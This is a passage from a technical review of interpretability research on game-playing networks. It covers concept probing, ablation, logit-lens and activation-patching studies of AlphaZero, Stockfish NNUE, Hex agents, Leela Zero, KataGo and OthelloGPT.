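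The errors do not show that layer 10 lacks the score Stockfish would give. A probe minimises its average error, and positions in the middle of a queen exchange are rare, so a mixture of activations that tracks the material left after the exchange would have a low error on nearly all other positions. To test the explanation, one could replace the labels with Stockfish's score at the end of each exchange and see whether the large errors disappear.

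McGrath and colleagues expect cases like this to be exceptional and say that many errors are probably simple failures of the probe. Still, looking at the worst errors takes little work and can show that a definition needs changing. If a concept is predictable in only half of the positions, comparing the two halves may suggest a better concept.

### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from concepts

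A readable concept might have nothing to do with the network's output. To study that relationship, the researchers fitted a model in the opposite direction, using the concepts to predict the value v that the network gives to a position:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, as the network does. The researchers minimised the average absolute error over 100,000 positions, having found that squared error made the piece weights too low.

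"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicts the network's evaluation of a position from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, leaving out positions where both sides have the same pieces. After 128,000 training steps, the weights in this prediction, divided by the pawn's weight, approach the usual values of 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

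The researchers then used six of Stockfish's scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, none of the weights differed significantly from zero. The weights of material and space did by 2,000 steps. Those of king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became substantial only from 32,000, about when probes suddenly became much better at reading these concepts. Doggers reports in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, on Chess.com, that material's weight reached a plateau and then fell while those of mobility and king safety grew. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero, which fits the probes' failure to read it from the last layer.

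Kramnik reached a similar order by watching games between checkpoints, before seeing the other results. The network from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he attributed mainly to better evaluation of material. The network from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to one, with 20 draws. He thought the main difference was king safety, because the earlier network underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The network's choice of openings also changed quickly between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that it needed concepts such as material and mobility to identify good opening moves.

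The weights do not prove that the network computes its evaluation from these six concepts. A side with active pieces often has other advantages, and the model's weight on mobility also reflects any of them that the other five concepts miss. Kramnik's observations support the order in which the concepts appear, but they are about the network's play, not its activations.

### Factors found without labels

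McGrath and colleagues also tried to find concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. The method takes a table Z of activations, which are never negative in this network, and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables that also have no negative entries:

Z ≈ SF

Each row of F is a factor, a fixed pattern across the 256 activations of a square. Each entry of S gives the strength of one factor on one square of one position. Because no entry of F or S can be negative, the factors can only add to the activations and can't cancel each other. As a result, they often correspond to recognisable parts.

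In the early layers, the factors supported what the probes had suggested and showed the network computing possible moves step by step over several layers. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

The method is a forerunner of the sparse autoencoder, which also rebuilds activations from a set of learned directions. But factorisation has no separate penalty that keeps most factors at zero on any given input, and it normally uses fewer factors than there are activations. The dictionary in Karvonen and colleagues' chess study has at least eight times as many entries as activations. McGrath and colleagues interpreted the factors by looking at where they were active on the board. Unlike the later dictionary studies, they did not score them against their own library of concepts.

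The unexplained factors also show how much the library leaves out. McGrath and colleagues describe their list as a starting point that falls far short of what people know about chess. It also could not include concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later looked for such concepts and taught them to four grandmasters. A forum post about McGrath and colleagues' preprint, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, raises the concern that the approach will be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can reliably write the concepts as code.

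### Correlation and its limits

McGrath and colleagues say that no r² threshold between 0 and 1 establishes that a concept is definitely present. A score below 1 can be due to the probe as well as the network. They imagine 64 activations, one per square, that show exactly where the opponent's queen can be captured. Queens are attacked much more often on some squares than on others, so a probe with an L1 penalty might keep only the weights for the most common squares. It would then miss captures on the other squares, even though the activations encode them.

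A high score has a different weakness, because the probe may have found something that is only correlated with the concept. Testing on new positions shows that the correlation holds in human games, but it may not hold in other kinds of position. The usual remedy is to change one thing at a time, which is difficult in chess. For example, if an enemy rook pins a queen to its king, moving the queen off the line stops the rook from capturing it but also puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once.

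Researchers can instead change the activations a probe uses to detect the concept and observe the effect on later layers. This would test whether the network uses that part of its activations. However, the change could produce a combination of activations that no real position would cause, and researchers might then learn little from the network's response about how it normally plays.

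## Whether a network uses the concepts a probe can read

The AlphaZero probes show which concepts are easy to read from a layer, but not which ones the network uses when it evaluates a position or chooses a move. Finding that out takes a second measurement, independent of the probe. Researchers have tried retraining a network without the concept, building positions in which an agent loses unless it plays the move the concept implies, and calculating how the moves each layer favours would change the concept's value.

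### The neural and the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish

From 2020 to 2023, Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a small neural network called NNUE, so researchers could run the two on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with version 14.1 on 100,000 positions in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). The hand-written evaluation adds up 13 concepts, including material, king safety and threats. NNUE returns only an evaluation, with no move probabilities.

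They fitted linear probes for the main hand-written concepts to NNUE's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read after the hidden layer. The r² for "winnable", a term that reduces the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while that for space hardly changed. Material had the highest r², and king safety and threats had the lowest.

To relate the concepts to the output, Pálsson and Björnsson predicted each evaluation from a weighted sum of the 13 concepts and divided the resulting r² among them using Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in r² when it joins the model, taken over the different orders in which the concepts could be added. The largest contributions, and some smaller ones, were:

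| Concept | Neural evaluation | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

Passed pawns and winnability contribute more to the neural evaluation than to the hand-written one. Material contributes less, and king safety contributes less than a quarter as much.

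Shapley values of this kind should add up to the r² of the whole model. The 13 values for the hand-written evaluation add up to 1, as expected for a plain sum of the concepts. The values for NNUE add up to about 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the concepts explain less than half of the variation in NNUE's output. By either figure, the hand-written concepts leave a substantial part of that variation unexplained.

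The low scores for king safety may reflect a weakness in the coded concept, rather than NNUE giving little weight to attacks on the king. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better. The hand-written code often overrated an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen, while NNUE's evaluation was more realistic. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety differently and better. If so, the low scores resemble the AlphaZero probe's large errors when a queen was about to be captured, which also reflected a weakness in the coded concept. Pálsson and Björnsson relied on manual inspection of positions selected for disagreement, so their evidence doesn't show how often the network is right.

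NNUE also detected a knight fork and a pawn about to promote with check in positions where the hand-written evaluation would have needed a search to detect them. McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's network can detect threats because it learns to predict moves as well as results. NNUE never learns to predict moves, so a network doesn't need that training to detect threats.

### Retraining without a concept

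Like the weights in the AlphaZero study, a Shapley value can reflect something else correlated with the concept. In a follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson measured importance through play instead. For each of six yes-or-no concepts, they removed every position where the concept was present from the training data and trained a new NNUE from scratch. The engine with the new network then played 9,000 games against the regular version.

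They measured the concept's importance by the loss of playing strength in Elo points. A loss of 32 points corresponds to a win rate of about 45.5 per cent against the regular version.

| Positions removed from training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
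| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are 3.3 to 3.8 points. Pálsson and Björnsson made up a concept that should not matter, five pawns on dark squares, and its loss is indistinguishable from zero.

They also checked whether the removal had changed the intended part of the evaluation. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the other networks did. The network trained without positions where one side had a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop.

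They then trained three kinds of probe on the second layer of the regular network and calculated the correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six concepts. They repeated the calculation after subtracting the probe's accuracy on the network trained without the concept, and after subtracting its accuracy on an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy alone | Minus network trained without the concept | Minus untrained network |
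|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Pálsson and Björnsson call the correlation for accuracy alone moderate. The probes read the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although removing the bishop pair lowered the Elo rating about twice as much as removing the knight pair. Subtracting the untrained baseline did not help. The subtraction isolates what training added to the probe's score, which may not be what matters for winning.

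With only six concepts, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97 by the standard approximation, so the differences between the three probes mean little. The correlation of 0.92 is more certain, with an interval from about 0.4 to 0.99, but it requires retraining a network for every concept. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, reports a training time of about 12 hours on one graphics card. Anyone who has retrained the network can measure the concept's importance directly by having the network play.

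The main evidence for using a more complex probe comes from another experiment in the same study. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. Any information in the rebuilt position must also be in the 32 numbers. As training went on, the rebuilt position showed White's queen more reliably, and a neural probe on the 32 numbers also got better at telling whether White had a queen, but a linear probe got worse. Pálsson suggests that something similar may explain why some concepts became harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers. The information could still be there in a non-linear form, as McGrath and colleagues had also proposed.

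Retraining links a concept to results, which no probe score can do, but the loss in Elo measures how much the network gained from seeing certain positions in training. It doesn't show whether the finished network uses a particular representation when it plays. The loss also depends on how common the concept is, so a concept that decides one game in a thousand would cause almost no loss, even if the network relied on it every time. The margins of error account for chance in the games but not for differences between training runs.

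The method suits simple facts about which pieces are on the board. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided concepts that appear in too many positions, because removing those positions would damage the training data in other ways. King safety would be even harder to remove because it is a continuous score.

### Testing an agent's moves in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and the pieces stay where they are for the rest of the game. Each player tries to join two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain, and a draw is impossible.

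Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied a program trained with the AlphaZero method on a 9×9 board. They coded nine concepts from guides for human players, each defined by one or more templates, or small patterns of pieces and empty cells. Seven help a player connect or block:

- In a bridge, two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player takes the other and the pieces connect.
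- The crescent, trapezoid and span are larger patterns that also guarantee a connection.
- An edge template guarantees a connection from one piece to the edge of the board.
- A ladder is a run of forced moves along an edge. In a bottleneck, the defender can hold off the attacker, while in a ladder escape, a piece already in the ladder's path lets the attacker break through.

The other two describe cells where playing is pointless. A dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player fills it. Captured cells come in pairs. If the opponent plays in one, the owner can play in the other and make the opponent's piece useless.

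The researchers built boards containing these templates instead of searching real games for them. They placed each template on an empty board, added random enemy pieces, and made negative examples by scattering the template's own pieces. This gave about 2,500 boards per concept. They also made a version in which the template was already connected to the edges, so using it would win the game at once. They call concepts in this version short-term and the others long-term.

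For a baseline, the Hex researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained another probe on the network's activations for the rearranged boards. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy between this probe and the one trained on the original boards. Unlike the random numbers in the AlphaZero chess study, the rearranged boards still contain all the information needed to detect the concept, but their cells are no longer arranged in a way that makes sense in Hex.

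The researchers then tested the agent's behaviour on each concept in 100 positions where it had to use that concept. For a bridge, they connected Black's two pieces to Black's edges and extended White's chain up to the gap between the two pieces. White plays into one of the two shared cells, and Black loses unless it replies in the other. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed if it never filled the forbidden cell while playing the game out against itself.

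The positions had to be forced because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one already-won position, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Such a slow win would look like a failure to see the bridge. When the researchers left out the opponent's threat, pass rates fell.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting and blocking concepts to win. Most of them also had high selectivity, though the long-term versions scored somewhat lower. The agent still filled dead or captured cells in a quarter of the tests, and the probes also read these two concepts less well. The agent may be unable to recognise a dead cell, or it may have no reason to avoid one, since a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided.

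The agent learned to use both ladder concepts, but their selectivity was low because a probe could detect them almost as well on the rearranged boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders have few possible configurations because they lie along the edges. A low score after subtracting a baseline can therefore mean that the concept was easy to detect in the baseline too, and it is weak evidence of whether the agent can use the concept.

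Performance on the behavioural tests started to improve about halfway through training, first when the agent used search and later when the network chose moves alone. Probe accuracy generally began to rise only after the first of these improvements, and both measures levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues infer that the agent first finds the concepts through search, and that the network learns them as it is trained to imitate the moves selected through search.

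This inference depends partly on the tests. Each position is one move from a loss, so a short search can find the saving reply by trying moves, without representing a bridge. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could treat every test as interrupting a chain that is about to win. They dated the start of an improvement to when a measure rose 5 per cent above its baseline, but pass rates and probe accuracies may not reach that threshold at comparable stages of learning. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low probe score partway through training as proof that the whole agent can't handle the concept.

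Short-term concepts were easiest to read in the network's final layers, and long-term concepts in its middle layers. This may be because concepts relevant to the next move are most useful close to the output. Another possible reason is that an edge-to-edge connection involves more of the board and takes more layers to compute.

The behavioural tests add evidence that the agent can act on a concept, but they don't connect that ability to the activations the probe reads. The study did not check whether the agent failed in the same positions as the probe, or whether changing the activations would change the agent's move. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses probes to change activations in a chess-playing language model.

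### Concept preferences at each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ask which concepts a layer's preferred moves would increase, without using a probe. They study the 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero mentioned earlier and use the Stockfish 8 scores from the AlphaZero study as their concepts.

To get move probabilities from an intermediate layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and pass the result to the part of the network that chooses moves. This technique is known as the logit lens. They then let Stockfish score the current position s and the position s_m that follows each legal move m. If π_ℓ(m) is the probability of the move at layer ℓ, the concept preference is

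Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) × (c(s_m) − c(s))

A layer's preference for a concept is the average change in that concept if the player picked moves according to the layer's probabilities. Suppose there are two legal moves, an attack that lowers the player's king safety by 30 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move that raises it by 10. A layer that gives the attack a probability of 0.7 has a preference of 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 10 = −18. If a later layer gives the attack a probability of only 0.2, the preference becomes 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2.

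In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The shift matters in puzzles where an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In their general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of those the network solves. To test whether the preference for safety was responsible, they used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a direction in the activations that changes the final preference for a given concept. Adjusting layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. With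 the same change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of a separate collection of about 8,600 forgotten puzzles.

This is stronger evidence of use than a correlation, because changing the activations changed the move. It is less clear that the change acted on safety in particular. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any change that favours such moves should help recover them. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts that better distinguish these types of move also tended to recover more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The two threat concepts and the vulnerability of the opponent's king recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts, but the player's own king safety recovered only slightly more.

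This measure shows only which moves a layer favours, and a layer can favour moves that improve king safety without computing king safety. A general preference for quiet moves might produce the same result. The measure also scores only the position right after the move, so it misses both the opponent's capture of a sacrificed piece and any checkmate that the sacrifice forces later. Many concepts are zero in positions without the relevant pieces, which pulls their averages towards zero, so the values can be compared across layers but not between concepts.

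The finding about king safety also depends on how Stockfish 8 defines it. A later version of the same hand-written evaluation overrated direct attacks on the king in the positions that Pálsson and Björnsson inspected. When Leela's late layers appear to favour king safety, they favour moves that this kind of code scores as safe, and a strong player might judge those moves differently.

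## Go: annotated games, ladders and liberties

Go has simpler rules than chess, but many of the ideas its players use most are harder to write as code. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones don't move once placed. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

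### What a program can decide

| Term | Meaning | How a program could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberties | Empty points next to a group | Count them |
| Atari | A threat to capture a group that has one liberty left | Count liberties |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one colour | Check the surrounding stones |
| Ladder | A zigzag chase in which every move threatens capture | Play it out to the end |
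| Life and death | Whether a group can avoid capture | Search, sometimes a very long one |
| Sente | The initiative, kept by moves the opponent has to answer | Engine estimates and a cut-off |
| Territory | Empty space a player controls | Estimate it until the game is nearly over |
| Influence | The long-range effect of stones | No short rule |
| Shape | How well a group's stones work together | No short rule |

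A ladder is easy to code because nearly every move is forced. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends to get two, and the attacker takes one away again. This repeats across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group escapes.

Sente is harder to label by rule than atari, because an atari is worth answering only if the threatened stones matter more than anything else on the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) therefore labels atari by rule but uses KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, for sente. It counts an atari as lacking sente only if the opponent's best move elsewhere is at least four points better than saving the stones. Territory is also hard to label by rule in the middle of a game. *AI Teaches Humans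 to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) takes it from KataGo's network, which rates each point from −1 (White's) to +1 (Black's).

Chess researchers could borrow dozens of concepts from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, but Go has no equivalent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), hand-written evaluation failed in Go because influence, territory and the survival of groups depend on the surrounding position. Go researchers therefore have fewer coded concepts to check learned features against, and those concepts cover local facts better than strategy.

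Language models can write code for the vaguer terms, but in Press and Golubev's experiments different models defined Go concepts differently, as they had with chess concepts. One model's code estimated territory from the density of nearby stones, while another's compared the two sides' control of areas at two scales.

### Labels taken from comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used human commentary as a source for the concepts they could not code. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

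One set of labels came from rules for four patterns: cuts (moves that keep two enemy groups apart), eyes, ladders and walls. A wall, for example, is four or more stones of one colour in a line. The other set recorded whether a comment contained each of 30 common Go terms. Sixty ordinary words, such as "the" and "hope", served as controls.

The researchers then trained linear probes on every layer of two networks and on the raw board. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program trained by AlphaZero-style self-play.

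Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A feature that is always on has an AUC of 0.5 however common the concept is, whereas its F1 depends on how common the concept is.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Self-play network |
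|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But a high AUC doesn't always indicate a Go concept. The control word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, above nearly every Go term, which Tomlin and colleagues attribute to its correlation with certain Go concepts. Pincers and joseki are most common in the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well just by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

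The coded patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words. The gap remains for cuts, eyes and walls, which have both kinds of label. As words, they average 0.67 and 0.71. Their coded versions must average at least 0.96 and 0.98, because the fourth pattern, ladders, scored lowest. Some of the difference may come from the task, since the rules for cuts and ladders label particular points on the board, while a comment can be about anything.

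### What a missing word means

Commentators have little reason to mention an atari, since both players can usually see it, so a position may contain one even if the comment doesn't say so. Comments also discuss things that never happen, such as an atari that a different move would have allowed.

These two kinds of error have different effects on the AUC. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 positions contain an atari, that commentators mention 300 of them, and that a probe detects atari perfectly. (The numbers are invented.) If nobody uses the word in other positions, the probe is right about all 300 positive labels but also fires on 1,700 of the 9,700 positions labelled negative. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUC is

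(1 + 300/300 − 1,700/9,700) / 2 = 0.91

Now suppose that commentators also write "atari" in 100 positions without one. The AUC of the same perfect probe falls to

(1 + 300/400 − 1,700/9,600) / 2 = 0.79

A network could therefore score 0.73 for atari whether it represents atari very well or badly, and the comments alone are not enough to tell which.

Commentators also omit things selectively, because they mention what they think the player needs to hear. A probe trained on their words therefore learns partly whether an atari is present and partly whether it is worth discussing. This affects how to interpret the study's best-known result, that probes read the coded patterns best in early layers and the comment terms best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the later layers encode high-level abstractions like those in the comments. The later layers may instead encode whatever matters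 for the next move, which is also what people comment on. The four coded patterns are also mostly local, so a convolutional network needs few layers to compute them.

### How Leela Zero judges ladders

Tomlin and colleagues' ladder rule labels a point if playing there would take a group from one liberty to exactly two, whether or not the group then escapes. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied the ladder's outcome by asking how a network detects a ladder breaker.

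The network was Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Each of its 40 blocks has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du avoided KataGo because its network receives ladder information as an input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, lists liberties and ladders among the features that a program computes for the network.

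As in AlphaZero, each block adds its output to the activations it receives. Du found that many channels therefore keep the same role for many layers. Some record the positions of one player's stones throughout the network, and channel 166 resembles the final move preferences from the early layers onward. This let Du examine individual channels without first learning a dictionary.

For the ladder experiment, Du generated 50 pairs of boards, one with a ladder breaker and one without. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one. Du then used activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one board into the network's computation for another. Here the activations came from the board with the breaker and went into the board without it. The effect of a patch is

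effect = (L_patched − L_none) / (L_breaker − L_none)

where L is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100 per cent means that the network treated the board as if the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers, which replaces only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9 per cent. This corresponds to a fall in the typical probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7 per cent. Information can travel only two points per layer in each direction, so the breaker in Du's example needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and the network evaluates the ladder almost as early as this limit allows.

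Channel 118 is still not a ladder detector. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the network's move preferences changed completely but the channel looked nearly the same. The channel also covers only one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run, and the other three appear to have similar channels. If each of the four channels detected breakers perfectly in its own direction, and the directions were equally common, each would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4 against the concept "this ladder has a breaker". Firing on boards without ladders would lower the F1 further. A dictionary feature that copied channel 118 would therefore look mediocre in a coverage test, even though the channel has a large effect on the move.

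Du also found channels whose activations looked like the ladder being played out move by move, but these channels had no causal role in the network's judgement. Du's results suggest that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics, whereas anyone who had named the channels by inspection would have concluded that it searches ahead.

This experiment needed a concept that a rule can check, so that Du could generate boards nobody had ever played and know the right answer for both boards in each pair. A collection of comments contains no such pairs. The result is limited because the controlled boards used simple breakers and only two starting lengths, and Leela Zero was much worse at judging shorter and longer ladders. Not all Go networks read ladders this well. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a purely convolutional network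 was 59.15 per cent accurate on ladders from human games. A version with some transformer blocks, which connect distant points directly, reached 80.01 per cent.

### Literal liberties and useful ones

A program can easily count liberties, but a network finds it hard when the group is large. Ju and colleagues describe an adversarial program that beat KataGo more than 90 per cent of the time by leading it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

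Chen and colleagues tested whether LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains Go moves, could recognize atari. They first trained it further on the games from the Tomlin study, replacing the comment-based labels with labels computed from rules. They then used 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. A move creates an atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second, where the enemy group has an extra liberty. The model got both positions right in 14.6 per cent of pairs and answered "atari" for both in 58.1 per cent. It seems to have learned to detect that a group is short of liberties without counting them exactly. The test measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the correct count was present in the activations.

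An exact count of liberties may also be the wrong label. In a comment on Du's post, an expert player expects networks to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group can have two literal liberties but three fighting liberties if the opponent must first play a connecting move to avoid being captured. A feature that tracked this more useful number would score lower when tested against the literal count, much as a feature for one kind of pin scores lower when tested against the definition of another.

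### Stone patterns in KataGo's evaluation

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, started from the network's output and asked which combinations of stones contribute to it. They took KataGo's estimate p of White's chance of winning, converted it to a score v = log(p/(1 − p)), and measured how v changes as stones disappear from the board. For two stones, the effect of the combination is

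I(1,2) = v(both) − v(only 1) − v(only 2) + v(neither)

If the four scores are 1.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the combination adds 0.6 beyond what the stones contribute separately. The general formula extends this calculation to larger sets of stones. The researchers also added "or" patterns, which have an effect if any of their stones is present. Because ten stones already have 1,024 subsets, the researchers analysed ten stones at a time and left the rest of the board fixed.

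Across 50 positions, more than 90 per cent of the patterns had only small effects, and the rest reproduced KataGo's scores well. This is weaker evidence about the network than it may seem, because the effects of all the "and" patterns add up to the score for any function. The only real finding is that few of them have large effects, and even that is partly due to the method, which divides the score between "and" and "or" patterns to minimise the total size of their effects.

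A single position still needed about 100 to 250 patterns, so Zhou and colleagues looked for smaller combinations shared by several patterns. They marked 50 of these combinations with guidance from professional players and calculated how much each one favoured White. Some results made sense to the players. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a combination lowered its value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was nearly wasted. They were confused by results from another game, where one set of three stones favoured White by 1.00 and another set, sharing two of those stones, favoured Black by 1.15.

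Zhou and colleagues treat such conflicts as possible new insights into Go. The conflicts could equally come from the method, because removing stones creates boards unlike those in KataGo's training. The researchers had to correct for one such distortion, which arose when one colour had many more stones than the other. Good shape has no coded definition that could decide between these explanations, and the players, who co-wrote the paper, interpreted the values after seeing them.

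### No dictionary study of Go

None of these studies trained a dictionary on a Go network, and searches in December 2026, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no study that did. The closest recent results were *Playing Dumb*, on chess, and *From States to Dynamics*, on Othello. The claim that Go can supply an answer key for checking dictionaries is therefore untested.

A first test could use Leela Zero, which receives neither liberties nor ladders as inputs. The library of coded concepts could include atari, eyes and ladder outcomes, with a separate label for each direction of a ladder so that a feature like channel 118 would not be scored lower for covering only one. Stone positions would be poor evidence because Leela Zero receives them directly, whereas the chess model of Karvonen and colleagues does not receive piece positions directly.

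## Othello: nine board features out of 180

Dictionary studies of Othello began in 2023 with OthelloGPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves. Unlike Leela Zero, it never receives the board as input and must infer the disc positions from the moves, so those positions are a fair test of what it has learned. In the best-known study, supervised probes could read 180 facts about the board, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer had a matching feature for only nine of them.

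### A network that sees only moves

Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player without a legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. An occupied square stays occupied, but its disc can change colour many times.

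Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers with 512 activations each, and its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. It was not given the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

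The model is less reliable over a whole game. In *From States to Dynamics*, 115 of the 1,000 games generated by sampling from its predictions contained an illegal move. The low error rate for single moves doesn't depend on the architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same random games, and all had error rates below 0.1 per cent.

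### Black and white, mine and theirs

A move's legality depends on the colours of the discs, so the network presumably tracks them. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer, and the researchers concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

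In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
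| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6 |

A short calculation shows why the wording matters so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

c = m × t

Suppose the activations contain both m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe can only compute w₁m + w₂t + b, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding them gives b > 0. The two cases with a white disc likewise give b < 0, so no linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can multiply m by t, so the apparent non-linearity came from labelling the discs as black or white.

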